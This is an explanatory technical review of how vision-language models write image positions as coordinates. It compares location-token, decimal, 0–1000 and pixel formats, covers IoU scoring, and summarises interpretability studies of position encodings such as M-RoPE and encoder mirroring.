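# How vision-language models turn image positions into coordinates: output formats and internal position representations

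## Visual grounding and the parts of a vision-language model

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and outputs text. Visual grounding is the task of finding the part of an image that a piece of text describes. The text often describes an object, but *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models* (Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit, 2025) also includes questions and instructions, such as a command to a program that operates a computer by clicking on the screen.

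The usual answer is a box. If a photograph of two dogs is 672 pixels wide and 448 pixels high, and the request is "the dog on the left", a correct answer could be 168, 112, 336, 336. The first two numbers give the top left corner of the box and the last two give its bottom right corner, measured in pixels rightward and downward from the top left corner of the photograph. This box is 168 pixels wide and 224 pixels high. A vision-language model typically writes the four numbers as text, the same way it writes a caption.

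### From the image to the written answer

According to Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit, most current models have the same three parts: a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. The encoder is usually a vision transformer. It cuts the image into a grid of small squares called patches and turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers). With patches of 14 by 14 pixels, the photograph of the dogs gives 48 columns and 32 rows, or 1,536 vectors. These pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes some information from the other vectors into each vector, so the vector for a patch of fur also comes to contain information about the rest of the dog.

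The connector, often a small network known as a projector, converts these vectors to the length the language model uses. Many projectors also make the grid coarser. Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, two generations of open models from Alibaba, merge every 2 × 2 block of vectors into one (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). For the dogs, that leaves 24 columns and 16 rows, or 384 vectors, each representing 28 × 28 pixels. A vector in the language model's input that represents a small region of the image is called an image token.

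Other models arrange their image tokens differently. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models* (Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig, 2026) compares two open families. LLaVA-1.5, the older and simpler one, resizes every image to 336 × 336 pixels and keeps all 24 × 24 vectors. InternVL-3.5 merges 2 × 2 blocks of vectors. It also cuts a large image into tiles and adds a small copy of the whole image, so a single dog can appear in two or more separate stretches of the input.

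In the Qwen-style grid, the dog's box covers 6 columns and 8 rows of image tokens. Its edges happen to fall exactly between cells, but the edges of real objects usually don't. A list of the dog's image tokens would therefore locate an edge only to within about 28 pixels, and any finer precision has to come from what the tokens' vectors contain.

The language model receives the image tokens and the request as one sequence. In Qwen2.5-VL, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the image vectors simply take their place there like the vector of any word. The language model then computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, picks one entry as the next output token, appends it to the sequence and starts again. Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *GroundingPI*, write this down for a model that they built specially for grounding:

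p(Y | I, P) = ∏ᵢ p(yᵢ | V, P, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

Here I is the image, P the request, V the image tokens, and Y the answer, made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. Each token depends on all the tokens before it. By the time the model writes the right edge of the box, it has already written the left edge and can't correct it.

Some models are built differently. Qwen3-VL takes features from three levels of its vision encoder and adds them to the first three layers of the language model, so image information enters more than once. Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google, has no separate vision encoder. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026) reports that visual features are hard to read from the vectors that enter Gemma's language model and become easiest to read around the ninth layer, which suggests that the early layers act as an encoder.

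Attention on its own treats its input as an unordered collection, so a network needs a position code, a signal that marks where each patch or token lies. Models apply one code in the vision encoder, to mark where a patch lies in the image, and another in the language model, to mark where a token lies in the combined sequence of image and text. Some models, including the Qwen-VL family with its M-RoPE code, also give image tokens separate height and width positions in the language model. The location in a written answer could in principle come from either code.

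### What the numbers mean and how a model spells them

A tokenizer is the program that cuts text into vocabulary entries, and different tokenizers split numbers differently. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) describes the main approaches. Qwen models give each digit its own token, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open GPT models have a single token for every number of up to three digits. The coordinate 168 is therefore three tokens in a Qwen model and one in a newer Llama model.

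The number of tokens can also differ between neighboring values. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) lists two tokens for 99 and three for 100 in Qwen and Gemma, but one for each number in Llama-3. Token counts for two Claude models in *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) are consistent with grouping digits in threes from the left, which would split 1344 into 134 and 4. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) reports that a decimal point mostly takes its own token in Qwen3, so 0.25 needs four tokens.

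None of these tokenizers encodes how large a number is. Dutulescu and colleagues point out that a model learns the vector for a number token from the contexts in which the token appears, which doesn't guarantee that the vectors for 153 and 154 will be close. This is awkward for coordinates, because an answer that is off by one is nearly right. Some developers avoid ordinary digits. Yu and colleagues, for example, add a thousand entries to their model's vocabulary, one for each coordinate value from 0 to 999. An added entry like this is called a location token.

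Writing a coordinate therefore involves two separate choices, a coordinate frame and a spelling, which together make up the coordinate format. The frame defines what the number means by setting where the origin lies, which axis comes first, and whether the unit is a pixel or a share of the image's width and height. The spelling is how the number is written in output tokens, whether as single digits, decimals or one location token.

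If a model measures in thousandths of the image's width and height instead of pixels, the dog's box becomes 250, 250, 500, 750. Only the frame has changed, because both answers are still strings of digits. A model with location tokens could keep this frame and change the spelling, writing the same four values in 4 tokens where a Qwen tokenizer needs 12 for the digits alone.

Changing the frame changes the quantity the model has to produce, while changing the spelling changes how the model writes that quantity. How much either change affects the model's internal computation has to be tested empirically. An experiment that changes both at once can't separate their effects, nor can a comparison of two finished models that differ in both.

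### Scoring a box or a click

The standard score for a box is intersection over union, or IoU. It is the area that the predicted box P shares with the correct box G, divided by the area that the two cover together:

IoU = |P ∩ G| / |P ∪ G|

A perfect match has an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0. If a model placed the dog's box 28 pixels too far to the right, the width of one image token, the IoU would be 0.71. At 56 pixels, a third of the box's width, it would be exactly 0.5. Accuracy at an IoU threshold is the share of test items whose IoU reaches that threshold. The usual threshold is 0.5, which is forgiving.

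*Ref-Adv* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how many imprecise boxes pass the usual threshold of 0.5. On a public subset of its benchmark, the largest Qwen2.5-VL model scores 54.0% at 0.5, 40.1% at 0.75 and 18.0% at 0.9, so two thirds of the boxes that pass at 0.5 fail at 0.9. The stricter thresholds are therefore more informative about how precisely a model turns a position into numbers.

RefCOCO, the best-known benchmark of this kind, tests whether a model can draw a box around the object that a short phrase describes in an everyday photograph. *Position Is All You Need* (2026) reports that it has 142,209 phrases for 50,000 objects. Recent models score above 90%, but the test is easy. Its phrases average 3.6 words, and when Dong and colleagues replaced each phrase with "the one", the same Qwen model still boxed the right object 35.1% of the time, so part of a RefCOCO score doesn't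 depend on the phrase.

*ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can find the button or other control that an instruction calls for in a high-resolution screenshot of professional software. It contains 1,581 instructions from 23 applications. The average target fills 0.07% of the screenshot, which on a screen of 3840 by 2160 pixels is equal in area to a square about 76 pixels on a side. The score is click accuracy, the share of predicted points that fall inside the target's box. If a model outputs a box, its center is used as the click, so a box of the wrong size still counts as correct if its center is inside the target's box.

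Both scores require the answer and the answer key to use the same coordinate frame. *Bel* (2026), a paper on programs that operate computers, describes a mismatch in a scoring script it reuses from another project. The script shrinks the 81 ScreenSpot-Pro screenshots above about 12.8 million pixels before the model receives them, then compares the model's click, in pixels of the shrunken image, with a target box in pixels of the original. The largest screenshots measure 6016 by 3384 pixels, and shrinking them to that limit reduces each side to about 79% of its length. A perfect click on a button at x = 5000 in the original would be recorded near x = 3965 and count as a miss.

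### Looking inside the model

Accuracy scores measure a model's answers but don't show how it arrived at them. To find that out, researchers have to examine activations, the vectors that the network computes in each layer.

A linear probe is a simple model, little more than a weighted sum, trained to predict some quantity from those activations. Schaumlöffel and colleagues trained one for each layer of several models, using 50,000 images, to predict the row and column of every image token in the grid, and tested the probes on 10,000 images. High accuracy at a layer means that a weighted sum can recover the position from that layer's activations.

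Ablation measures how much performance drops when something is removed. In the same study, the researchers replaced the image tokens that overlap the requested object with an average vector from unrelated images. The localization score of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 fell from 35.3% to 5.9%. Replacing a similar number of random image tokens left the score at 35.1%. This control makes the result convincing, because almost any network performs worse when enough of it is damaged.

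Attention knockout blocks attention between chosen tokens without removing their vectors. Schaumlöffel and colleagues prevented all tokens after the image from attending to the object's image tokens, four layers at a time. In LLaVA-1.5, this seriously harmed performance in the early and middle layers but had very little effect in the later ones. The model seems to have already collected the information it needs from those tokens by the later layers.

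Activation patching means copying activations from one run of a model into another and checking whether the second run's output changes to match the first's. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used a small vision transformer they had trained to count shapes. The model answered 2 for an image of a square and a rectangle, and 1 for an image of only the square. When they copied the activations in an early layer at the rectangle's location from the first run into the second, the answer changed from 1 to 2.

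A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. The probe may be exploiting correlated features, a risk that *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) warns about. This could happen with location. Sky is usually at the top of a photograph, so a probe that detects sky can guess the row fairly well without any position code. One safeguard, which *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes for probes of language models, is a control task with random labels, since a probe that also does well on those is memorizing.

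Even a sound probe may detect information that the model doesn't use in its answer. Huang and Chang also trained probes on their counting model. In its final layers, a probe could read the total count from the vector of a single shape with more than 90% accuracy, yet patching those vectors no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, the probe recovered the count poorly, but copying the square's vector from the two-shape run into the one-shape run still changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though the square was in both images. A weak probe result therefore doesn't prove that a vector is irrelevant. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) tests probe findings more directly by combining probing with ablation. It wipes out the activations where a probe did well, wipes out random ones for comparison, and measures how many answers change in each case.

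The counting model is a toy, but a similar gap appears in full vision-language models. Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, asked ten of them which quadrant of an image an object lies in. At a chosen layer, they shifted the activation at the object's name from the average for one quadrant toward the average for another. Earlier work had found a location signal in the early layers, but shifting activations there changed almost no answers. The effect on answers usually peaked between layers 8 and 16 in the smaller models and between layers 20 and 32 in the larger ones.

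Wang and Xu used multiple-choice questions and measured the effect by the probabilities of the four answer letters, a very different task from writing out a box. Results can depend on the answer format. In Janus-Pro-7B, the push raised the share of answers that switched to the target quadrant by 40 percentage points more than a random push of the same size did. But when the model wrote its answer out in full, pushing its activations did not change accuracy.

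## The four coordinate formats and what each asks the model to compute

The examples from here on use one box in an image 1120 pixels wide and 560 pixels high. The box's top left corner is at x = 300, y = 100 and its bottom right corner is at x = 580, y = 400, measured in pixels from the top left corner of the image. The box is therefore 280 pixels wide and 300 pixels high.

Models have nearly always written a box like this in one of four formats. Two come from the 2023 research models Kosmos-2 and Shikra. Most current models use one of the other two, which are the pixel coordinates of Qwen2.5-VL and the 0–1000 scale of Qwen3-VL.

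### Kosmos-2: one token per grid cell

*KOSMOS-2* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a Microsoft model of about 1.6 billion parameters that answers with location tokens. A 32 × 32 grid divides the image into 1,024 equal cells, and the vocabulary has an added token for each cell. The model writes a box as two location tokens, one for the cell containing the top left corner and then one for the cell containing the bottom right corner, between opening and closing markers. A program converts the answer back to pixels by taking the center of each cell.

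In the example image, each cell is 35 pixels wide and 17.5 pixels high. Counting from zero, the top left corner of the box lies in column 8 and row 5. If the cells are numbered row by row, also from zero, that is cell 32 × 5 + 8 = 168. The bottom right corner lies in column 16 and row 22, which is cell 720, so the whole answer is 168, 720. The centers of these cells are at (297.5, 96.25) and (577.5, 393.75), so the edges of the decoded box are off by 2.5 to 6.25 pixels.

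The number 168 is a label for a cell in the image, not a coordinate. Cell 169 lies to its right and cell 200 directly below it. Peng and colleagues initialized the vectors of the new tokens at random, so the model had to learn from examples that these cells are neighbors. Their training collection contains 137 million boxes, an average of about 268,000 corners for each cell.

The model therefore has to choose one of 1,024 labels, and it must determine both the row and the column before it writes the first corner. It doesn't have to form any digits. Kosmos-2 receives every image at 224 × 224 pixels, so the model doesn't have to allow for image size. Each cell covers 7 × 7 pixels and each patch covers 14 × 14, so the model has to work out which quarter of a patch contains the corner.

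Halving the width of the grid cells quadruples the number of tokens, and a grid with 1,000 steps along each side would need a million. Yu and colleagues reach the same precision with a thousand location tokens, but they need four tokens for each box. *PhysMoE* (2026) keeps one token per point without a grid. The token holds x and y as decimals between 0 and 1, and the model computes the token's vector by interpolating between the position vectors that the vision encoder already uses for its patches. This ties the token to the encoder's position code from the start, whereas Kosmos-2 had to learn that connection in training.

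### Shikra: decimals in plain text

*Shikra* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adds nothing to the vocabulary and writes a box as ordinary text in square brackets, in the order left, top, right, bottom. Each value is a fraction of the image's width or height, given to three decimals by default. The example box becomes [0.268, 0.179, 0.518, 0.714]. A point takes two numbers. Boxes and points can appear anywhere in a sentence, in both the user's question and the model's answer.

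One advantage is that a model can write coordinates to two decimals or four with the same vocabulary, whereas a finer set of location tokens requires new entries and more training. The disadvantage is longer output. The four values take 20 tokens if the tokenizer gives each digit and each decimal point its own token. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this becomes a problem when an image contains many objects.

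With a fixed number of decimals, every digit has a fixed place value. The first digit after the point narrows the left edge of the example box to a strip 112 pixels wide, the second to about 11 pixels and the third to about one. The model can therefore output a rough position first and refine it with later digits, which Kosmos-2 can't do.

Shikra writes coordinates to three decimal places, but the third isn't necessarily accurate. Its vision encoder outputs a 16 × 16 grid of vectors, so each image token covers 0.0625 of the image's width, more than sixty times the smallest step the model can write (0.001). Any precision finer than one grid cell has to come from the content of the vectors.

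### The 0–1000 scale

Qwen3-VL and many other models multiply the share by 1,000 and round it to a whole number. The example box becomes 268, 179, 518, 714. Shikra uses the same coordinate frame but writes the values as decimals. Dropping the zero and the decimal point saves two tokens per value, or eight per box. However, the digits no longer have fixed place values. An edge at 0.025 of the width becomes 25, so a leading 2 can mean 20 as well as 200.

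Any frame that scales width and height separately distorts shapes. In the example image, one unit on the 0–1000 scale is 1.12 pixels horizontally and 0.56 pixels vertically, so the box, nearly square in pixels, is 250 units wide and 535 units high. A reader needs the image's proportions to recover the box's true proportions from these numbers.

### Qwen2.5-VL: pixels

Qwen2.5-VL writes the example box as 300, 100, 580, 400. These are absolute pixel coordinates in the image that the model receives. According to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), preprocessing first resizes every image so that its height and width are multiples of 28. The example image already meets this requirement, at 40 × 28 pixels across and 20 × 28 down, but a 1000 × 500 photograph might be resized to 1008 × 504. The program that reads the model's answer would then have to convert the coordinates back to the original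 scale, so that x = 504 becomes x = 500.

The table compares the formats on the example box. The token counts assume one token per digit and leave out commas, brackets and markers. The rounding error is the farthest an edge can move when an exact position is written in the format and read back.

| Format | The box as written | Tokens for the values | Largest rounding error, across and down | IoU after rounding |
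|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos-2 location tokens | 168, 720 | 2 | 17.5 and 8.75 pixels | 0.950 |
| Shikra decimals | 0.268, 0.179, 0.518, 0.714 | 20 | 0.56 and 0.28 pixels | 0.998 |
| 0–1000 scale | 268, 179, 518, 714 | 12 | 0.56 and 0.28 pixels | 0.998 |
| Qwen2.5-VL pixels | 300, 100, 580, 400 | 12 | 0.5 and 0.5 pixels | 1.000 |

For an object of this size, rounding hardly matters in any of the formats. Even the Kosmos-2 box would pass an IoU threshold of 0.9. Rounding matters more for small targets. The average target in ScreenSpot-Pro is about 76 pixels on a side on a 3840 × 2160 screen, where a Kosmos-2 cell would be 120 pixels wide. Both corners of the box could easily fall in the same column of cells, and decoding them by their centers would give a box with no width. (At 224 × 224 pixels, the target would be only about four pixels wide, so Kosmos-2 would also have trouble detecting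 it.) On the same screen, rounding to the 0–1000 scale moves an edge by at most 1.92 pixels, or about 2.5% of the target's width, which is small enough to ignore for clicking.

### Why Qwen changed to pixels and back

Alibaba's *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* argues for pixel coordinates over the traditional normalized ones because normalized coordinates don't represent an object's original size and position. According to the report, pixel values let the model learn about scale directly and handle images of different resolutions better, which improves detection and localization.

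Qwen3-VL went back to normalized coordinates, on a scale of 0 to 1000. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* gives three reasons for the change: the scale makes the model more robust to changes in resolution and aspect ratio, simplifies post-processing, and makes the coordinates easier to use in other programs.

So the same team has credited first one coordinate frame and then the other with better handling of varied resolutions. Neither passage includes a measurement to support the claim, and the two models also differ in their vision encoders and training data.

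Normalized coordinates discard an object's size in pixels. A box 250 units wide is 280 pixels wide in the example image and 560 pixels wide in an image of twice the width. But the Qwen2.5-VL report overstates the benefit of pixel coordinates when it refers to capturing "real-world scale", because a camera with twice the resolution doubles the pixel width of the same dog.

The argument from post-processing is sound regardless of how well the model localizes. An image token in Qwen3-VL covers 32 × 32 pixels, and *CutVerse* (2026), a test of programs that operate video and image editors, describes rounding image sizes to multiples of 32 in its Qwen3-VL setup. The example image's height, 560, isn't a multiple of 32, so it has to change to about 576. In pixels of the resized image, the top and bottom edges of the box move from 100 and 400 to about 103 and 411. On the 0–1000 scale they remain 179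 and 714. A program can scale those values to the original image's size without knowing how the image was resized.

### From an image token to a number

What remains is the disagreement about resolution. It becomes clearer if one writes down how the location of an image token determines each number.

Take image tokens that are 28 pixels wide, as in Qwen2.5-VL, and an image with W columns of them. Suppose an edge lies in column c, counted from zero, at a distance of d pixels from the left side of that column. Its pixel value x and its normalized value n are

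x = 28c + d

n = 1000(28c + d) / (28W)

The left edge of the example box is 20 pixels into column 10, because 28 × 10 + 20 = 300. The image has 40 columns, so it is 28 × 40 = 1120 pixels wide, and n = 1000 × 300 / 1120, which rounds to 268. The vertical coordinates work the same way, with rows instead of columns.

Now suppose the model receives the same image enlarged to 2240 × 1120 pixels. The image takes up twice as many tokens in each direction.

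| | 1120 × 560 image | 2240 × 1120 image |
|---|---|---|
| Columns of image tokens | 40 | 80 |
| Place of the left edge | column 10, offset 20 | column 21, offset 12 |
| Pixel value of the left edge | 300 | 600 |
| Normalized value of the left edge | 268 | 268 |
| Width of one column in pixels | 28 | 28 |
| Width of one column in thousandths | 25 | 12.5 |

In pixels, each column adds 28, whatever the size of the image. But the right edge moves from 580 to 1160 in the larger image, gaining a digit, and a model trained mostly on small images has had few such large values in its training data.

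On the 0–1000 scale, coordinates always stay between 0 and 1000, and enlarging the image doesn't change the answer. But column 10 starts at 125 in the enlarged image, down from 250 in the original, so the model now needs the width W as well as the column to compute the coordinate.

This matches the two claims about resolution. The claim for Qwen2.5-VL's format could be based on its fixed rule, and the claim for Qwen3-VL's format on its fixed range. Both are advantages, but the formulas don't show which matters more.

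They don't even show which number is harder to compute, because they start from the column, and a network may not. If the activations already contain the position as a share of the width, u = (28c + d) / (28W), then n = 1000u is the fixed rule, and x = 28W × u needs the image's width. Which frame is easier for a model depends on the position information that its earlier parts supply. Qwen2.5-VL's vision encoder uses a rotary position code based on the patch grid. Qwen3-VL's encoder has such a code too, but it also has learned position vectors that it interpolates to fit each image's size, and these could provide something close to u. The change of encoder would suit the change of frame, although the team doesn't connect the two.

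The difference between pixel and normalized coordinates nearly disappears when all images have the same size. W is then constant, so n is x multiplied by a fixed factor. For images of 1120 × 560 pixels, the factor is about 0.893 horizontally and 1.786 vertically. A weighted sum of activations that gives the pixel value will also give the normalized value once its weights are rescaled. This applies to Kosmos-2, which resizes every image to 224 × 224, and to LLaVA-1.5, which uses 336 × 336.

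An experiment therefore has to vary the image size to show whether a model works internally in pixels or in shares of the width. Even at a single size, the model has to write different text for each coordinate frame, since the left edge is 300 in one and 268 in the other. The same information about position can be enough for both answers, but the last step from position to digits has to differ.

### Conventions in 2026 models

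*LookAnything* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models on finding what a person in a picture is looking at, and had to adapt its prompts and scoring to each model's coordinates. All the models place the origin at the top left, but they differ in unit and axis order. Many smaller models keep the convention of the model they build on. For example, RoboBrain-2.0, a robotics model based on Qwen2.5, answers in pixels, while its successor RoboBrain-2.5, built on the newer Qwen generation, uses the 0–1000 scale.

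Google's Gemini models put the vertical coordinate first, so they would write the example box as 179, 268, 714, 518. A program that expects x first would read this as a wide box instead of a tall one, and its IoU with the correct box would be only 0.30. In *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) avoided this ambiguity by asking for each point with x and y labeled separately.

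Whether a scale ends at 999 or 1000 matters much less. *CutVerse* gives a conversion for Qwen3-VL that divides by 999, while the Qwen team describes a range up to 1000. The two conversions differ by about 0.3 pixels for the left edge of the example box, and by not much more than one pixel anywhere in the image.

When a model answers in pixels, the harder problem is knowing which version of the image its coordinates refer to. Shi and colleagues placed a black dot at known positions in a 1600 × 1000 pixel image and asked for its center. Anthropic's service had shrunk the image to 1389 × 868 pixels, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave coordinates for that smaller copy. After rescaling, its answers were within 2.3 pixels of the dot. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 5.5, is less predictable when an image exceeds its limit of 4,784 image tokens, sometimes giving coordinates for the shrunken copy and sometimes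 for the original. *GUI-Primitives* (2026) reports hidden resizing in all three closed services it tested, and had to rescale 1,297 of Claude Sonnet's 1,581 answers on ScreenSpot-Pro.

Studies also use different formats with the same model. *BOP-Refer* (Hodan, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), a test of finding household and industrial objects, prompts the GPT and Claude models for pixels. Tang and colleagues found no fixed convention in OpenAI's documentation and asked GPT-5.6 for the 0–1000 scale. In *Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?* (2026), Claude writes coordinates as fractions of the screen size, and the program does the division. For the example box, the first coordinate would be 300/1120, the pixel value over the screen width. In the same study, Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, writes decimals between 0 and 1, much as Shikra did.

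The table below therefore lists conventions that developers document or that researchers found workable, and some models can also use another. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 located the single dot to within about a pixel, whether they answered in pixels or on the 0–1000 scale. Other models do much worse outside their usual convention; *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports this for a small Qwen3-VL model.

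| Models | Unit | First axis | Remarks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-6.1 | pixels | x | no fixed convention in the documentation of GPT-5.6 | Hodan and colleagues; Tang and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to 5.5 | pixels | x | | Hodan and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 4 | 0–1000 | y | Gemini 4 mixes both units when the prompt asks for pixels | Tang and colleagues; Hodan and colleagues; Shi and colleagues |
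| Gemma 4 | 0–1000 | y | | Hodan and colleagues |
| Qwen3-VL and later Qwen models | 0–1000 | x | | Tang and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-VL and robot models built on it | pixels | x | an older model, still in use as a base | Tang and colleagues |
| InternVL3 and InternVL3.5 | 0–1000 | x | usually between markers that open and close the box | Tang and colleagues |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0–1000 | x | | Tang and colleagues |
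| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0–999 | x | | Tang and colleagues |
| Grok-4.6 | 0–1000 | x | no documented convention; the prompt sets it | Tang and colleagues |

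## How patch positions are encoded and which encoding the answer depends on

The vision encoder and the language model each encode position separately, so researchers can change one encoding, leave the other alone and check whether the answer moves. In Qwen and InternVL models, the answer depends mostly on the encoder's position encoding. In older models such as LLaVA-1.5, wrong positions in the language model ruin the bounding boxes.

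### Tables and rotations

The simpler kind of encoding is a learned absolute embedding. The encoder has a table with one vector for each cell of the patch grid and adds the matching vector to each patch before the first layer. InternVL3's table covers a 32 × 32 grid.

A rotary code adds nothing to the patch. It acts inside attention, where every token produces a query vector and a key vector, and the dot product of one token's query with another token's key determines how strongly the first attends to the second. The rotary code splits these vectors into pairs of numbers and turns each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. At position p, a pair (a, b) becomes

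(a cos pθ − b sin pθ, a sin pθ + b cos pθ)

where θ is a fixed angle per position for that pair, in radians. In the dot product of a query at position p with a key at position q, only the difference (p − q)θ matters.

Suppose θ is 0.5 radians per column, the query pair is (1, 0) and the key pair is (0, 1). With the query in column 4, this pair adds sin(2 × 0.5) = 0.84 to the dot product if the key is in column 2, and −0.84 if the key is in column 6. The query token therefore attends more to tokens on its left than on its right. Moving both the query and the key ten columns in the same direction does not change the amount added.

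A two-dimensional rotary encoding rotates some pairs of query and key components according to the patch's row and others according to its column. Qwen2.5-VL's encoder assigns half of the pairs to each axis, with rotation speeds that start at one radian per patch.

Learned position tables and rotary codes make position available at different stages. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to tell whether a patch belonged to the left, middle or right of three squares. The probes were perfectly accurate at the encoder's input in Gemma 3, which has a learned table, but in Qwen2-VL, which has only the rotary code, they started at chance and became perfectly accurate by the tenth layer.

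### M-RoPE and the speed of each axis

An ordinary language model with rotary position embeddings numbers its tokens in one sequence and rotates each pair of components in the query and key vectors by an angle proportional to the token's number. LLaVA-1.5, Shikra and InternVL3 treat image tokens the same way. In LLaVA-1.5's 24 × 24 grid, moving one patch to the right raises the position id by 1, and moving one patch down raises it by 24.

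M-RoPE gives each token three position ids, for time, height and width, and all three are equal for a text token. Suppose 15 text tokens, numbered 0 to 14, come before the 1120 × 560 pixel example image, which has 40 columns and 20 rows of tokens. The top left corner of the example box is in row 3, column 10, so the token there gets time 15, height 18 and width 25. The text after the image continues at 55, one above the largest id in the image.

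Qwen2.5-VL's language model has 64 pairs in each query and key. Numbered from 0 to 63, pair i turns by 10^(−6i/64) radians per position. M-RoPE assigns them in three blocks:

| Position id | Pairs | Radians per position | Largest turn across the example image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 to 15 | 1 to 0.039 | 0 |
| Height | 16 to 39 | 0.032 to 0.00022 | 0.60 |
| Width | 40 to 63 | 0.00018 to 0.0000012 | 0.0069 |

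Width gets the slowest block, so even its fastest pair turns by only 0.0069 radians, or 0.4 degrees, between the first and last columns of the example image. In the small calculation above, two tokens at opposite edges of the image would contribute about 0.007 instead of 0.84. The language model therefore gets very little information about columns from these ids.

Qwen3-VL interleaves the three axes instead. The first pair goes to time, the second to height, the third to width, the fourth to time again, and so on, so every axis has fast and slow pairs. The Qwen team made this change mainly because the uneven split hurt the understanding of long videos, but it also affects single images. The fastest width pair now turns by roughly 0.6 radians (about 35 degrees) per column, compared with a hundredth of a degree in the older layout.

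### Mirroring one code at a time

Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, changed the patch positions without moving any pixels. In an encoder with W columns of patches, they gave the patch in column w the position W − 1 − w, so that it entered attention as if it were in the mirrored column. They then compared the model's answer after this edit with its answer for the same image flipped left to right.

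A model that relied entirely on the encoder's position code would output 540, 100, 820, 400 for the example box. The object would be there if the image were flipped, but its pixels haven't moved.

The box test used RefCOCO phrases containing "left" or "right", with images that had another object of the same kind on the other side. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which normally writes pixel coordinates, had 131 usable items. When the encoder's columns were mirrored, the model's box matched the one it gave for the flipped image, at an IoU of at least 0.5, on 57.3% of these items, compared with 3.8% without the edit. The 3-billion-parameter version matched on 56.4% of 140 items, compared with 5.7% without the edit.

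In the matching cases, the model's choice of object and its coordinates both follow the encoder's position encoding. When asked for "the dog on the left", the model picks the dog whose pixels are on the right and writes coordinates on the left side of the image.

Mirroring the width ids in the language model had no visible effect. The match rates were 3.8% and 5.7%, exactly as without an edit.

Most of the study uses multiple-choice questions from CV-Bench, such as whether one object is to the left or right of another. The next table shows the share of answers that each edit changed, counting only the left–right questions that each model answered correctly for both the original and the flipped image.

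| Model | Encoder's code | Language model's code | Encoder columns mirrored | Language-model width ids mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | rotary | M-RoPE | 83.3% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | rotary | M-RoPE | 95.4% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | table and rotary | interleaved M-RoPE | 93.9% | 2.0% |
| InternVL3-2B | table | one sequence | 88.5% | 2.5% |
| InternVL3-8B | table | one sequence | 95.5% | 1.2% |

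Mirroring the encoder's columns changed only 3.1% to 7.8% of the answers about above and below, so the edit mainly affects the left–right axis. Consistent with this, when the researchers did the reverse, flipping the pixels but restoring the original positions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed the answer it had given for the flipped image on 84.1% of the left–right questions.

Most of the effect in this model comes from four of the encoder's 32 layers, which let every patch attend to every other. The other 28 restrict attention to small windows. Mirroring the positions in only the four full-attention layers changed 95.4% of the answers, as many as mirroring them in every layer. Mirroring them in all 28 windowed layers changed 6.7%, a small effect that is expected when the task is to compare distant objects. Mirroring them in the last layer alone changed 72.5%, which can't be predicted from the architecture.

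### Why the language-model test is weak in Qwen2.5-VL

The lack of effect from mirroring the width ids in the language model is weak evidence that the model ignores them, because M-RoPE rotates the width pairs very slowly. In an image 36 tokens wide, mirroring these ids rotates each pair of dimensions by at most 0.0062 radians. The model's input barely changes, so its answer stays the same whether or not it uses the ids.

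The same test is much stronger in InternVL3-2B, which numbers its tokens in one sequence. Mirroring the position ids within each row moves them by up to 15 positions and changes the rotation angles by 0.32 radians on average, yet it changed only 2.5% of the answers. The test should also be strong in Qwen3-VL-4B, because interleaving gives it fast-rotating width pairs, but mirroring changed only 2.0% of that model's answers.

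A language model could also infer columns from the order of the image tokens. To test this, Cui, Yang and colleagues moved Qwen2.5-VL's image tokens to mirrored places in the sequence but kept each token's position ids. This changed 2.3% to 2.9% of the left–right answers. Reversing the order of the rows, which should not affect left and right, changed slightly more of them.

There is good evidence that answers to left–right questions don't depend on the language model's position ids, but all the stronger tests used multiple choice. With written boxes, the researchers mirrored the ids only in Qwen2.5-VL, the model where the test is weakest.

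The language model's position information has some use even for telling left from right. When the researchers removed the column information from the encoder, accuracy fell to between 48.0% and 50.1%, about chance for two options. On the few questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-2B still answered correctly in both orientations (47 and 44, respectively), mirroring the language model's ids and token order together changed close to 30% of the answers. With so few questions, the size of this effect is uncertain.

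### Random shuffles and side effects

When a question has only two possible answers, any disturbance that changes a correct answer produces the "mirrored" one. To measure how much of the effect comes from disruption alone, the researchers also shuffled the encoder's columns at random. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the shuffles changed half as many answers as the mirror did. This would happen if the model followed the order of the two objects, because a random shuffle reverses that order half the time. It would also happen if the shuffles disrupted the model so much that it answered at random.

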